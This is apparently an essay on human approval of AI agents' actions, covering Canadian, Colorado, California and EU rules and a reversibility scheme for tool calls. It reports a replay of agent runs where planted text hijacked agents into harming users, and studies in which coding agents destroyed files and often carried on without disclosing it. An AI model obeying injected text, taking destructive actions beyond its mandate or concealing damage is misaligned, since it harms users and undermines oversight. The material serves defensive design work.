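A list treats a decision as either covered or not, whereas Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades systems by impact level. The Treasury Board issued the directive in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. A system's level depends on its likely effects on people's rights, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems.

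| Level | Impact | Typical duration and reversibility | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
| **II** | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| **III** | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
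| **IV** | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

Other requirements increase with the level. From Level II upward, the department must get a review from a qualified expert, publish the review or a summary, and tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system. At Level III it must also train its staff to use the system and prepare a backup in case the system fails.

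Of these instruments, Canada's comes closest to an authorization rule. It requires a person to make the decision once the impact is high enough, whereas Colorado offers human review after an adverse outcome. Canada also lets the system decide alone at the lower levels, so officials can focus on more serious cases.

Departments find a system's impact level by completing a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It covers the data, the algorithm and the decision, including whether the decision's effects are reversible and how long they will last. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum. Systems that score up to 25% are Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV.

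This method could understate a decision's impact. Reversibility and duration are only two questions among dozens, so a department could answer that the effects are irreversible and perpetual and still end up at Level II because the data and the algorithm are simple, even though the descriptions in the table would suggest Level IV. A simple algorithm may make fewer mistakes, but its simplicity doesn't make a mistake less harmful to the person affected.

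The deduction for safeguards creates a similar problem. A department earns points for measures such as consulting experts, checking the quality of its data and offering an appeal. If it earns at least 80% of the available points, it can take 15% off its impact score. A system that scored 58% would then fall to about 49%, moving from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Good data reduces the number of wrong decisions and an appeal may correct some of them, but neither makes an uncorrected mistake less serious for the person affected. Approval rules would work better if an irreversible effect were enough to require approval, regardless of the rest of the score.

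A level also applies to the whole system, although its actions may differ greatly. An agent that administers a disability benefit might change a postal address, approve a claim and stop someone's payments. Stopping the payments could leave the person without money for food. A developer could use Canada's scale to grade each type of action separately, so that the agent would need a person's decision to stop payments but not to change an address. The address change might still need some protection, since a mistake could send a letter about the payments to the wrong house.

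### Harm outside the list and trivial actions inside it

The Uber suspensions show the biggest gap in Colorado's list. Suppose a ride-hailing company's agent blocks a Colorado driver for suspected fraud. If the driver is an independent contractor, the block falls outside the employment domain, which requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship. Even if the driver were an employee, the company could cite the exclusion for fraud prevention. Colorado could close the gap by redrafting its list, since California's list includes independent contractors and the AI Act's entry on employment covers decisions to end "work-related contractual relationships".

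Some gaps are harder to foresee. Colorado's list has no telephone domain that would cover the Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract. But the attorney general's August draft defines financial services to include instalment payment plans, so refusing her might have counted as a consequential decision if the contract had let her pay for a handset in instalments. The handset is probably the less important part of the contract, since she could buy a cheap one elsewhere but needs a phone connection to deal with employers, doctors and her bank.

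Content moderation causes a similar difficulty. A marketplace's agent that removes a rude review and one that closes a trader's only shop may both be moderating content, even though the trader could lose her whole income. A legislator may have good reasons not to regulate what platforms publish, but those reasons have little to do with whether an employee should check the case before the marketplace closes the shop.

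Lists also include actions that hardly matter. The August draft counts "transmitting or exchanging funds" as a financial service. If a payment app's agent refuses to send $10 to a customer's friend, it has arguably denied the customer access to that service. The app's lawyers could argue that the refusal is low-stakes, but the exclusion for low-stakes decisions covers only those that don't materially influence access, and the agent did stop the transfer. If a company required an employee to approve every such refusal, many of the reviews would be unnecessary.

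One way to reduce these false alarms is to require approval only for unfavourable decisions. The Colorado act requires an explanation only after an "adverse outcome", which broadly means a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access, or gives them materially worse terms that have a similar effect. An agent that follows this distinction could renew a scholarship by itself but would need approval to cancel one. The distinction works less well when people compete for the same thing. A landlord's agent that accepts one applicant for a flat has in effect rejected the others, so a rule that applied only to explicit rejections would allow the most important action without approval.

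A company can use a list more safely if it treats it as a starting point, as OMB does. It can require approval for every type of action in a listed domain, then exempt those it has examined and found harmless, such as refusing a $10 transfer. It also needs to add serious actions that legislators left out, such as closing a trader's shop or deleting a production database.

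## Which step in a chain counts as the decision

Requiring approval for every rejected rental application only works if the software can tell which step is the rejection. A landlord's AI agent may take a dozen steps to reject someone, including opening the application, searching court records, matching a name, ranking the applicants and sending an email. If the agent mistakes a stranger's eviction record for the applicant's, the error happens when it matches the name, even though only the email looks like a decision. Courts and legislators have faced the same problem in lending and hiring, where a computer produces a score and somebody else acts on it.

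### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, after a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to, for example, repay a loan. The company calculates a score by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the others did.

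A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

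One can reasonably argue that the lender's refusal is the only decision and that calculating the credit score is a preparatory act. The score has no effect by itself, and the lender is free to ignore it.

The Court disagreed, and took Article 22's three conditions in turn. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered the term broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the score also met the second condition, that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. On the third condition, the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the score played such a determining role, the Court held that it was itself a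 decision.

The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court didn't say how strongly. A lender that follows the score in "almost all cases" clearly meets that test. It is less clear whether a lender that departed from the score in a third of cases would.

For anyone designing approval prompts, the most important part of the ruling is that the Court applied the word "solely" to how SCHUFA produced the score, not to how the bank produced the refusal. A bank employee's signature on the refusal letter doesn't make the score less automated. It seems to follow that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person later in the chain if the automated step has in practice already settled the outcome.

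### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have had a right to information about the logic of her score but no way to get it. SCHUFA would not have owed her the information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have owed it but generally could not have provided it, because SCHUFA did not disclose its method.

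Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the company that has the information. It also means SCHUFA may calculate such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the German law on scoring provided a valid exception, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

The same gap can open when a landlord rents a screening agent from a software vendor and sees only the words "not recommended". The act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026 handles this differently. The landlord remains responsible for the explanation, but the vendor must supply the information reasonably necessary to give one, along with instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review. This is simpler for the applicant, who only has to deal with the landlord. But some of the gap remains, because the vendor can withhold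 some information if it tells the landlord it is doing so, and the landlord only has to pass on the details of the tool and its data that the vendor provides.

If one company runs the whole chain, most of the gap disappears, because the company that rejects the applicant can find out how its own agent assessed her. This part of the Court's reasoning concerned three separate parties, so a lawyer couldn't simply apply it to a company's internal agent.

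The idea of a determining step is still useful to the company's engineers. In the landlord's case, that step is matching the applicant to the eviction record. If the agent asks at that point whether the record is the applicant's, the landlord can compare dates of birth and previous addresses in a minute. If it asks only when the email is ready to send, the landlord has to reconstruct everything that led up to it, and probably won't.

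### Three tests of influence

Instead of "solely", Colorado and California each chose a different word for how much a computer must contribute.

Colorado has the broadest test. Its act covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

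The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave two possible tests for whether a factor is negligible. Under the first, a factor is negligible only if its impact is trifling, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor can be negligible if independent information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a bank's agent flags a small inconsistency in a loan application, and the loan officer then refuses the loan after studying three years of accounts. The flag might well be more than negligible under the first test, but it would probably be negligible under the second. The department's October draft used the second test, a choice Crenshaw welcomed on behalf of business.

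California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* notes that the rules don't define "replace" on its own, although it is hard to think of a system that replaces human decision-making without substantially replacing it. The rules no longer mention artificial intelligence, and one commenter feared that companies would escape them by calling their algorithms AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the definition covers any technology that does what it describes.

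An example in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules shows how the tests differ. An employer gives an automated score the same weight as the scores from employees who interviewed the candidate. In Colorado, the employer would have to explain the score's role to a rejected candidate. In California, the rules probably wouldn't apply if whoever made the final choice had properly considered the interviews as well as the automated score. Under the GDPR, the rejection itself is not solely automated. The candidate could argue that the score was itself a decision, as in SCHUFA, but that would be harder to show when the interviewers' scores carried equal weight.

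CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act where a person "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. This would have removed most of the act's value, because a person can have full authority and still defer to the output. OQ's bank, for example, presumably had full authority to lend to her when it refused the loan.

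Colorado's act excludes AI that only summarises, organises or presents information for a person to review, unless it also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion is narrower than it may look. An agent that organises information by putting an eviction record in the applicant's file also infers that the record is hers, and in this case that inference decides whether she gets the flat.

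### What counts as human involvement

California and Colorado both describe what a person must do for their involvement to count. California uses its conditions to determine whether its rules apply, while Colorado uses its conditions to define the "meaningful human review" that someone can request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable.

| | California: "human involvement" | Colorado: "meaningful human review" |
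|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override the decision |
| **Evidence** | Reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information | Considers the relevant primary evidence that is available |
| **Competence** | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training in conducting the review |
| **Knowledge of the system** | No separate condition | Can find out its intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors |
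| **Deference** | Any change must rest on the reviewer's own analysis | Must not default to the output |

Suppose the landlord's property manager is prompted "Reject this applicant?" and clicks "yes" two seconds later. The manager has authority to refuse and may be well trained, but nobody can analyse an eviction record in two seconds, so the click fails California's condition about evidence. It fails Colorado's for the same reason, and because the manager has defaulted to the agent's proposal. The Amsterdam judges in the Uber case took a similar view of staff involvement that was little more than symbolic.

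Even a careful manager couldn't properly review the decision if the prompt showed only the agent's recommendation. The prompt also has to include the record itself and the details the agent used to match it. This may still not meet Colorado's requirements if the manager doesn't know, for example, that the agent matches people by name alone.

Colorado's act requires a reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider primary evidence, and not default to the output. Crenshaw left out the last two requirements when arguing that the state's October draft was too prescriptive about reviews.

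Crenshaw has a better objection to another provision of the drafts, which presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A well-trained reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool, so Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy. The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the rules still presume influence where an employer reviews a score or recommendation about someone before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

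This seems a fair way to divide the work, because the employer can keep records of its reviews and the candidate can't. But agreement alone is weak evidence of who is deciding. If a manager has approved 198 of the agent's last 200 proposed rejections, the agent may in effect be deciding, or it may just be good at screening.

Colorado's August notice offered a way to distinguish these. Under its first option, an employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Software can easily support this by showing the manager the application and the evidence, asking for a judgment, and only then revealing the agent's proposal. This takes longer than a yes-or-no prompt, so a company might do it for one rejection in ten and use the results to judge how reliable the other approvals are.

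### Harmless calls that combine

Engineers face a related problem when actions that are harmless separately cause harm together. Suppose an accountant's agent reads the payroll file to answer a question about overtime and later emails a supplier about an invoice. If the email contains the staff's salaries, the company has leaked them, but software that checks each call separately would treat it like any other email to a supplier.

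Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, test a session rule, which takes earlier calls into account. They sort tool calls into five classes by how recoverable their effects are, from no effect to irreversible, and their software asks for approval for the three least recoverable. Under the session rule, once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out moves into the irreversible class, unless every destination is on a company-approved list. Sending data out counts as irreversible because nobody can make an outsider forget what they have read. The agent can therefore read the payroll file without interruption but has to ask before it emails an unlisted supplier.

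A simple rule that allows reading but requires approval before writing would also stop the email, because sending a message is a form of writing. The rule is harder to apply to calls that don't fit either category. Visiting a web page looks like reading, but the agent also sends a request to somebody else's server, so information can leave the company that way too.

### The replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing benchmarks and counted the steps where each rule would have required approval. In 949 runs, the benchmark designers had planted text intended to turn the agent against its user. The other 1,209 were benign. The planted text worked in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

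| Rule | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Approval points in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask only before high-severity calls** | 9 | 1,087 |
| **Ask before writing, not before reading** | 18 | 1,895 |
| **Session rule** | 29 | 1,904 |
| **Variant treating web visits as ordinary reading** | 18 | 1,891 |
| **Earlier version treating every web visit as irreversible** | 29 | 1,911 |

The session rule held all 29 harmful actions, 11 more than the read/write rule, and added only nine approval points across the benign runs. The last two rows make this weaker evidence for tracking sessions, because all 11 extra actions depend on treating web visits as a way for data to leave. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the advantage vanished. The earlier version, which treated every web visit as suspect, also held all 29. The extra held actions therefore seem to come from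 how the rule treats web visits, while tracking what the agent had read seems to have saved about seven prompts.

The session rule is also disruptive. It would have triggered prompts for about 22% of the calls in benign runs. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally succeeded, 651 would have included at least one prompt. The read/write rule is almost exactly as disruptive, so a company that already prompts this often can get better coverage with little added disruption, but the comparison doesn't show that prompting this often is worthwhile.

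Since this was a replay, nobody answered the prompts. A distracted user might have approved some of the 29 harmful actions, and a refusal could have changed what the agent did next. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The researchers also had to judge how the benchmarks' tools fitted their classes, and they left out 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to a particular action. The result is a reason to test the rule in a live product, where users would answer the prompts and the agent would have to respond to refusals.

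In ordinary office work, the rule may also be too crude to separate sensitive data from harmless data. Almost every task begins with reading something, and whether the agent has read the payroll or the lunch menu, it then has to ask before sending anything to an unlisted destination. The replay used an empty list of approved destinations. A company could reduce the prompts by adding its regular suppliers to the list, but the rule would then let the agent send them the payroll without asking.

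The rule also protects a particular interest, keeping information inside the company. This helps the employees whose salaries are in the file, but it doesn't help the rental applicant, because the agent can change her status to "rejected" in the landlord's own database without sending anything out.

### Approving a call, a plan or a session

A prompt about a single call is precise. The accountant can see the supplier's address and the text of the email, and the harness can ensure that the agent sends exactly that. But the accountant may not know where a figure in the email came from.

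A plan shows how the steps fit together. If the agent proposes to open the payroll file, check the overdue invoices and email the suppliers, the accountant can ask what the payroll has to do with the invoices. Reviewing the plan helps only if the accountant is willing to reject a bad one and the software stops the agent when it departs from an approved one. The reviewer also sees the plan before the agent has gathered the facts, so a landlord who approves a plan to "check eviction records and reject applicants with a match" can't know that one of the matches will be wrong.

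A session is a good unit for deciding when to ask for approval, since software can keep track of far more of what an agent has read than a person can. But it is too broad a unit for the approval itself, because someone who approves everything an agent does for the rest of a session is permitting in advance actions that neither the person nor the agent can yet describe. It may also be unclear when a session ends. Waghmare and Sufi cleared the rule's memory before each recorded run, but a company whose agent works from saved notes for weeks would need to track the data for as long as the agent keeps it.

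None of these units suits decisions as spread out as Uber's fares, where the pricing formula is the thing to approve.

The landlord could combine these approaches. She could approve the screening plan once, with a rule that a name alone is never enough for a match. The software would then ask her whenever the agent was about to attach an eviction record to an applicant, and show her the record and the application side by side. If she confirmed the match and decided to reject the applicant because of it, the agent could send the rejection email without asking again.

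## Whether the action can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi's session rule is part of a larger scheme that sorts tool calls by whether anyone can undo them. People generally take more care over actions they can't undo, so irreversibility is an intuitive reason to ask for approval. Researchers used reversibility to train robots years before language models could send email.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

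In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, and a researcher usually resets everything between attempts. If a robot arm pushes a block off the table, it can't practise again until someone picks the block up. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined an agent as safe if, whenever someone stops it, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They proved that working out whether a plan that meets this definition exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also showed that sorting individual actions into safe and unsafe isn't enough, because an action's safety can depend on how often the agent repeats it.

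*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to do a task and also to return to the start. Before each action, a learned "reset policy" estimated how likely the agent was to get back to the start afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the reset policy took over and the action never ran. In a simple grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. This works much like an approval prompt, except that a learned estimate replaces the person. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person stepped in when the agent requested help, reset the environment and labelled which recent states had been irreversible, so that the agent could learn to avoid them.

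Even small risks of an irreversible mistake add up over many steps. If each step has a probability of at least ε of causing one, the chance of avoiding one for t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. At a risk of one in a thousand per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an irreversible mistake and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, simulated a robot arm working at a table. As they moved the arm's targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could always get them back. Developers can similarly make a software agent's mistakes recoverable, even if the agent makes just as many.

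### The five Reversibility Classes

Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it, according to *POLAR* (2026). This definition is enough for moving blocks on a table, but in an office it also matters who can carry out those further actions, what they cost, and whether anyone outside has already seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, take all of this into account.

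| Class | What recovery takes | Illustration | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a calendar | Act |
| **R1: restorable** | Putting back the exact prior state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| **R2: compensable** | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Buying a train ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
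| **R3: hard to recover** | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask each time |
| **R4: irreversible** | No further action is enough | Emailing staff salaries to a supplier | Never act autonomously |

An action that changes something belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

- The prior state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the action.
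- The principal can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may record what an agent changed, but undoing the change also requires permission to reverse it and effects that can still be reversed. Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address and the shop's log shows the old one. If only administrators can edit addresses, another employee who spots the mistake can't fix it. If a courier has already left a parcel at the wrong house, correcting the address won't bring the parcel back.

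A call's most serious effect determines its class. Some tools can do very different things depending on their inputs, so the scheme also has rules that lower the class of a call whose inputs match a narrow, known form. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also run a function that changes something, so Waghmare and Sufi don't accept that word alone as evidence that a call is harmless.

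The software asks for approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves all others to the product's own permission rules. By default, it therefore treats "hard to recover" and "irreversible" actions the same way, but a company can configure it to block the higher classes.

### Why unknown tools go into R4

If nobody has classified a tool and no trusted label describes it, the software treats it as R4. A false alarm interrupts someone only for a moment, while a miss could let the agent wipe a disk. The default also gives developers a reason to document how to reverse what their tools do, since doing so can remove the prompts. A server security tool from rfxn is stricter and blocks any command it doesn't recognise unless the operator explicitly overrides the block.

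This caution could lead to many prompts, because most tools are unknown. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, a tiny fraction of all published tools. A company that connected its agent to many unlisted tools without trusted labels would get a prompt even when the agent was only trying to read something.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with the help of AI. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so R4, the irreversible class, holds more than half of the tools that change anything. But in Anthropic's sample of real tool calls, only 0.8% looked irreversible. The two sources define irreversibility differently, but agents probably also spend far more time reading and editing than sending and deleting.

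### Why existing tool labels give different answers

An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a label is missing, the cautious answer applies, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that can change or destroy things and interact with the outside world.

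None of the labels covers whether an action can be undone, and destructiveness is a poor substitute. Someone may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but a sender can't take back an email, even though sending it destroys nothing.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. The result differed from the registry for 118 tools, about a quarter.

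In 81 of those cases, the labels translated to R4, but the registry listed a lower class. Twenty-two of these tools were R0 in the registry but had no label marking them as read-only. For many of the others, the translation was probably too coarse. For example, a project tracker on another company's server is part of the outside world, but an employee who closes the wrong task there can reopen it. The translation also can't produce R2, because no label indicates whether someone can compensate for an action. The results therefore differed for all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

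For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the software asked for approval. Relying on the labels would add prompts for 41 of them and remove prompts for 20. Ten of those 20 were labeled read-only even though the registry put them in R4. Either the registry is too strict about these ten, or software that trusts the labels would let the agent do something irreversible without asking.

A dishonest server can also mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), therefore recommends enforcing important limits by other means, such as isolating the agent from the network. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal for a new label stating whether a tool's effects are reversible, but the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification still has only the original four labels. A yes-or-no label would leave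 out who can reverse the effects and for how long. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) suggests treating reversibility as "a contract on each registered tool", which could include these conditions.

### Why 75 matches out of 148 is not an accuracy rate

To check the draft registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools. He rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Seventy-five of his ratings matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

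The 51% figure doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because there are no known correct ratings to compare against, and a mismatch doesn't show which rating is wrong. Sufi is also one of the scheme's two authors, and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

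The sample also over-represents the hardest cases because it includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. If the match rate within each class held for all 536 tools, the overall rate would be about 74%.

Some mismatches come from different views of what counts as an effect. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies a guest from another company. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify the action by whether someone can restore the meeting's original time. A reviewer who counted the notification as information reaching an outsider would choose a higher class.

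Sufi's ratings matched 28 of 34 draft R0 labels and 30 of 34 draft R4 labels, but only one of 31 draft R1 labels. He moved the other 30 to a higher class. R1 is the class in which the scheme lets an agent change something without asking, so a company most needs to get these labels right. Trying to restore the prior state would be a better test than relying on anyone's reading of a tool's description.

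### When a correct undo erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi did try it, and found that an undo can work exactly as intended and still destroy something.

An agent might rewrite a paragraph of a shared budget document after the software has saved a copy. A colleague then corrects a figure in another paragraph. If the user later notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong and restores the saved copy, this removes the colleague's correction along with the agent's edit.

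In the researchers' tests, restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's later edit every time. When they restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since, the colleague's edit survived but so did the agent's mistake. The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

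Undoing an agent's action in a database can erase work that someone else added later. Say an agent creates a table of supplier contacts that nobody asked for, and a colleague finds it useful and adds a new supplier. The obvious way to undo the agent's action is to delete the table. When Waghmare and Sufi did this, the database matched its original state exactly, but the colleague's row was gone. A check that only compared the database before and after would have reported success. When they added a safeguard that checked for rows added later, it blocked the deletion.

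An undo can even reverse the wrong change. Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code, has a command that removes the latest saved change. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent, the command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's there.

These were small tests on made-up files, with only one person or program making changes at a time, so they don't show how often undo fails in real offices. They do suggest that an action on a shared file or database belongs in R1 only if the software checks for later changes before it restores anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work on the same data at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

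### Undoing and compensating

Many actions have no undo that restores the exact earlier state, but someone can compensate for them. Compensation is a new action that leaves things in a state someone accepts as good enough.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea of compensating actions to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on "sagas", which are long jobs made up of steps that each have a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel for a conference, only to find the conference full, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller would get most of the money back after any fees.

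Waghmare and Sufi put an action in R2 only if the cost is limited and knowable in advance and the principal accepts whatever difference remains, so a refund button alone is not enough. The affected person has no say. If a gym's agent charges a member €300 by mistake and the gym refunds it three days later, the gym may consider the matter closed. But if the member's rent payment bounced in the meantime, the refund doesn't undo the bank charge or the trouble with her landlord. A company that wants its approval rules to protect customers should also ask whether the customer would accept the result.

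The tianpan.co post points out that other people may also have reacted to the original action in ways they can't reverse. A restaurant that turned away other guests because of an agent's booking can't call them back when the agent cancels.

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

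### Time limits and disclosure

An action can often be undone only for a limited time. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that lets several agents work on the same data, saves the information needed to reverse each action but deletes that information once the agent's session is final. Similarly, if a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deletion goes from R1 to R4 on the 31st day because the file can no longer be restored.

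A time limit therefore helps only if someone notices the mistake soon enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% later and 8% never. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable losses, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so these figures probably overstate how often the damage is permanent.

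The users in these reports could see their own files. Other people affected by an agent's action may find out much later, if at all. The rental applicant whom an agent matched to a stranger's eviction record might discover the mistake only after several landlords had turned her down. A 30-day limit would do more to protect the landlord from accidental deletions than to protect her.

Disclosure is irreversible from the start. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and under their scheme a company can't lower that class. The consequences can still vary widely. If an agent leaks a password, the company can make it useless by changing it, but there is no equivalent fix if the agent leaks employees' salaries.

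### Moving an action into a lower class

Developers can often change a tool to make its actions easier to reverse. Zhong and colleagues observe that frequent approval prompts lead many users to approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. Making mistakes recoverable may therefore protect users better than asking for their approval.

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to save a copy first. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the delete command, so *CoAgent* gives each tool a preparation step that saves the contents beforehand. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy can move an action into R1, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class and the agent has to ask for authorization. A copy also restores only what was saved, so saving a customer's file doesn't help reverse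 a payment that the agent triggers by editing the file. irredux, an add-on for Claude Code, takes a snapshot of the user's working files and asks only about actions that no snapshot can reverse.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary file system (99% of the time) and interrupted the user less. This is unusual, because most ways of catching more mistakes also interrupt the user more.

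How much a saved copy helps depends on the agent's job. When Waghmare and Sufi added saved copies to their replay of recorded runs, the number of prompts in benign runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. Those agents mostly worked in areas such as retail, airline bookings and telecoms, where few actions edit a private file. A coding agent would benefit much more because it edits files frequently.

Drafts help with some actions that can't be undone by restoring a saved copy. Safin and Balta distinguish a pending case note, which a caseworker can still amend, from a submitted filing, which can be reversed only through a formal cancellation or appeal. They stress that reversibility is a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval doesn't make a filing easier to withdraw. An agent that writes drafts can prepare ten letters to suppliers without asking for approval, and a person can then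 review and send them together. Sending them is still irreversible, but it takes one decision instead of ten. *Cordon* (2026) builds this into software that can roll back an agent's local changes but holds messages and other outward effects until it has checked them.

Another option is to delay the action and let someone stop it. If an email waits in a queue for ten minutes, cancelling it during that time leaves no trace outside the company. The rfxn tool instead acts first, blocking a suspicious internet address immediately and then notifying the operator, who has 15 minutes to veto the block. Both arrangements avoid a prompt, but they depend on someone paying attention, because the email still goes out if nobody cancels it.

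In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen summarises the aim as making actions "not matter until they've been reviewed". But a user who accepts 300 changes at the end of the day without reading them has only postponed the risk.

### Harmful reversible actions and harmless irreversible ones

Some actions do harm before anyone reverses them. Suppose the landlord's agent changes an applicant's status to "rejected" in the landlord's database. The database keeps the old status, the landlord can restore it in seconds, and no outsider has seen the change. The action meets all three requirements for R1, so the agent can act first and notify the landlord afterwards. But the flat may have gone to someone else by the time the landlord reads the notification.

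Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would handle Uber's driver suspensions better, because it puts changes to people's access in R3 even when they are easy to reverse. This exception is sensible, but the reason for it is the harm of losing access rather than the difficulty of restoring it. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility can't replace an assessment of severity, and Canada's impact levels are based on both.

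Some irreversible actions hardly matter. An agent that emails a supplier "Thanks, the invoice arrived" has delivered content to an outsider, so the email falls in R4 alongside the leaked salaries, and the suggested policy would require someone to authorize it. Office workers send many such messages, so a company that applied the policy strictly would constantly get unnecessary authorization requests.

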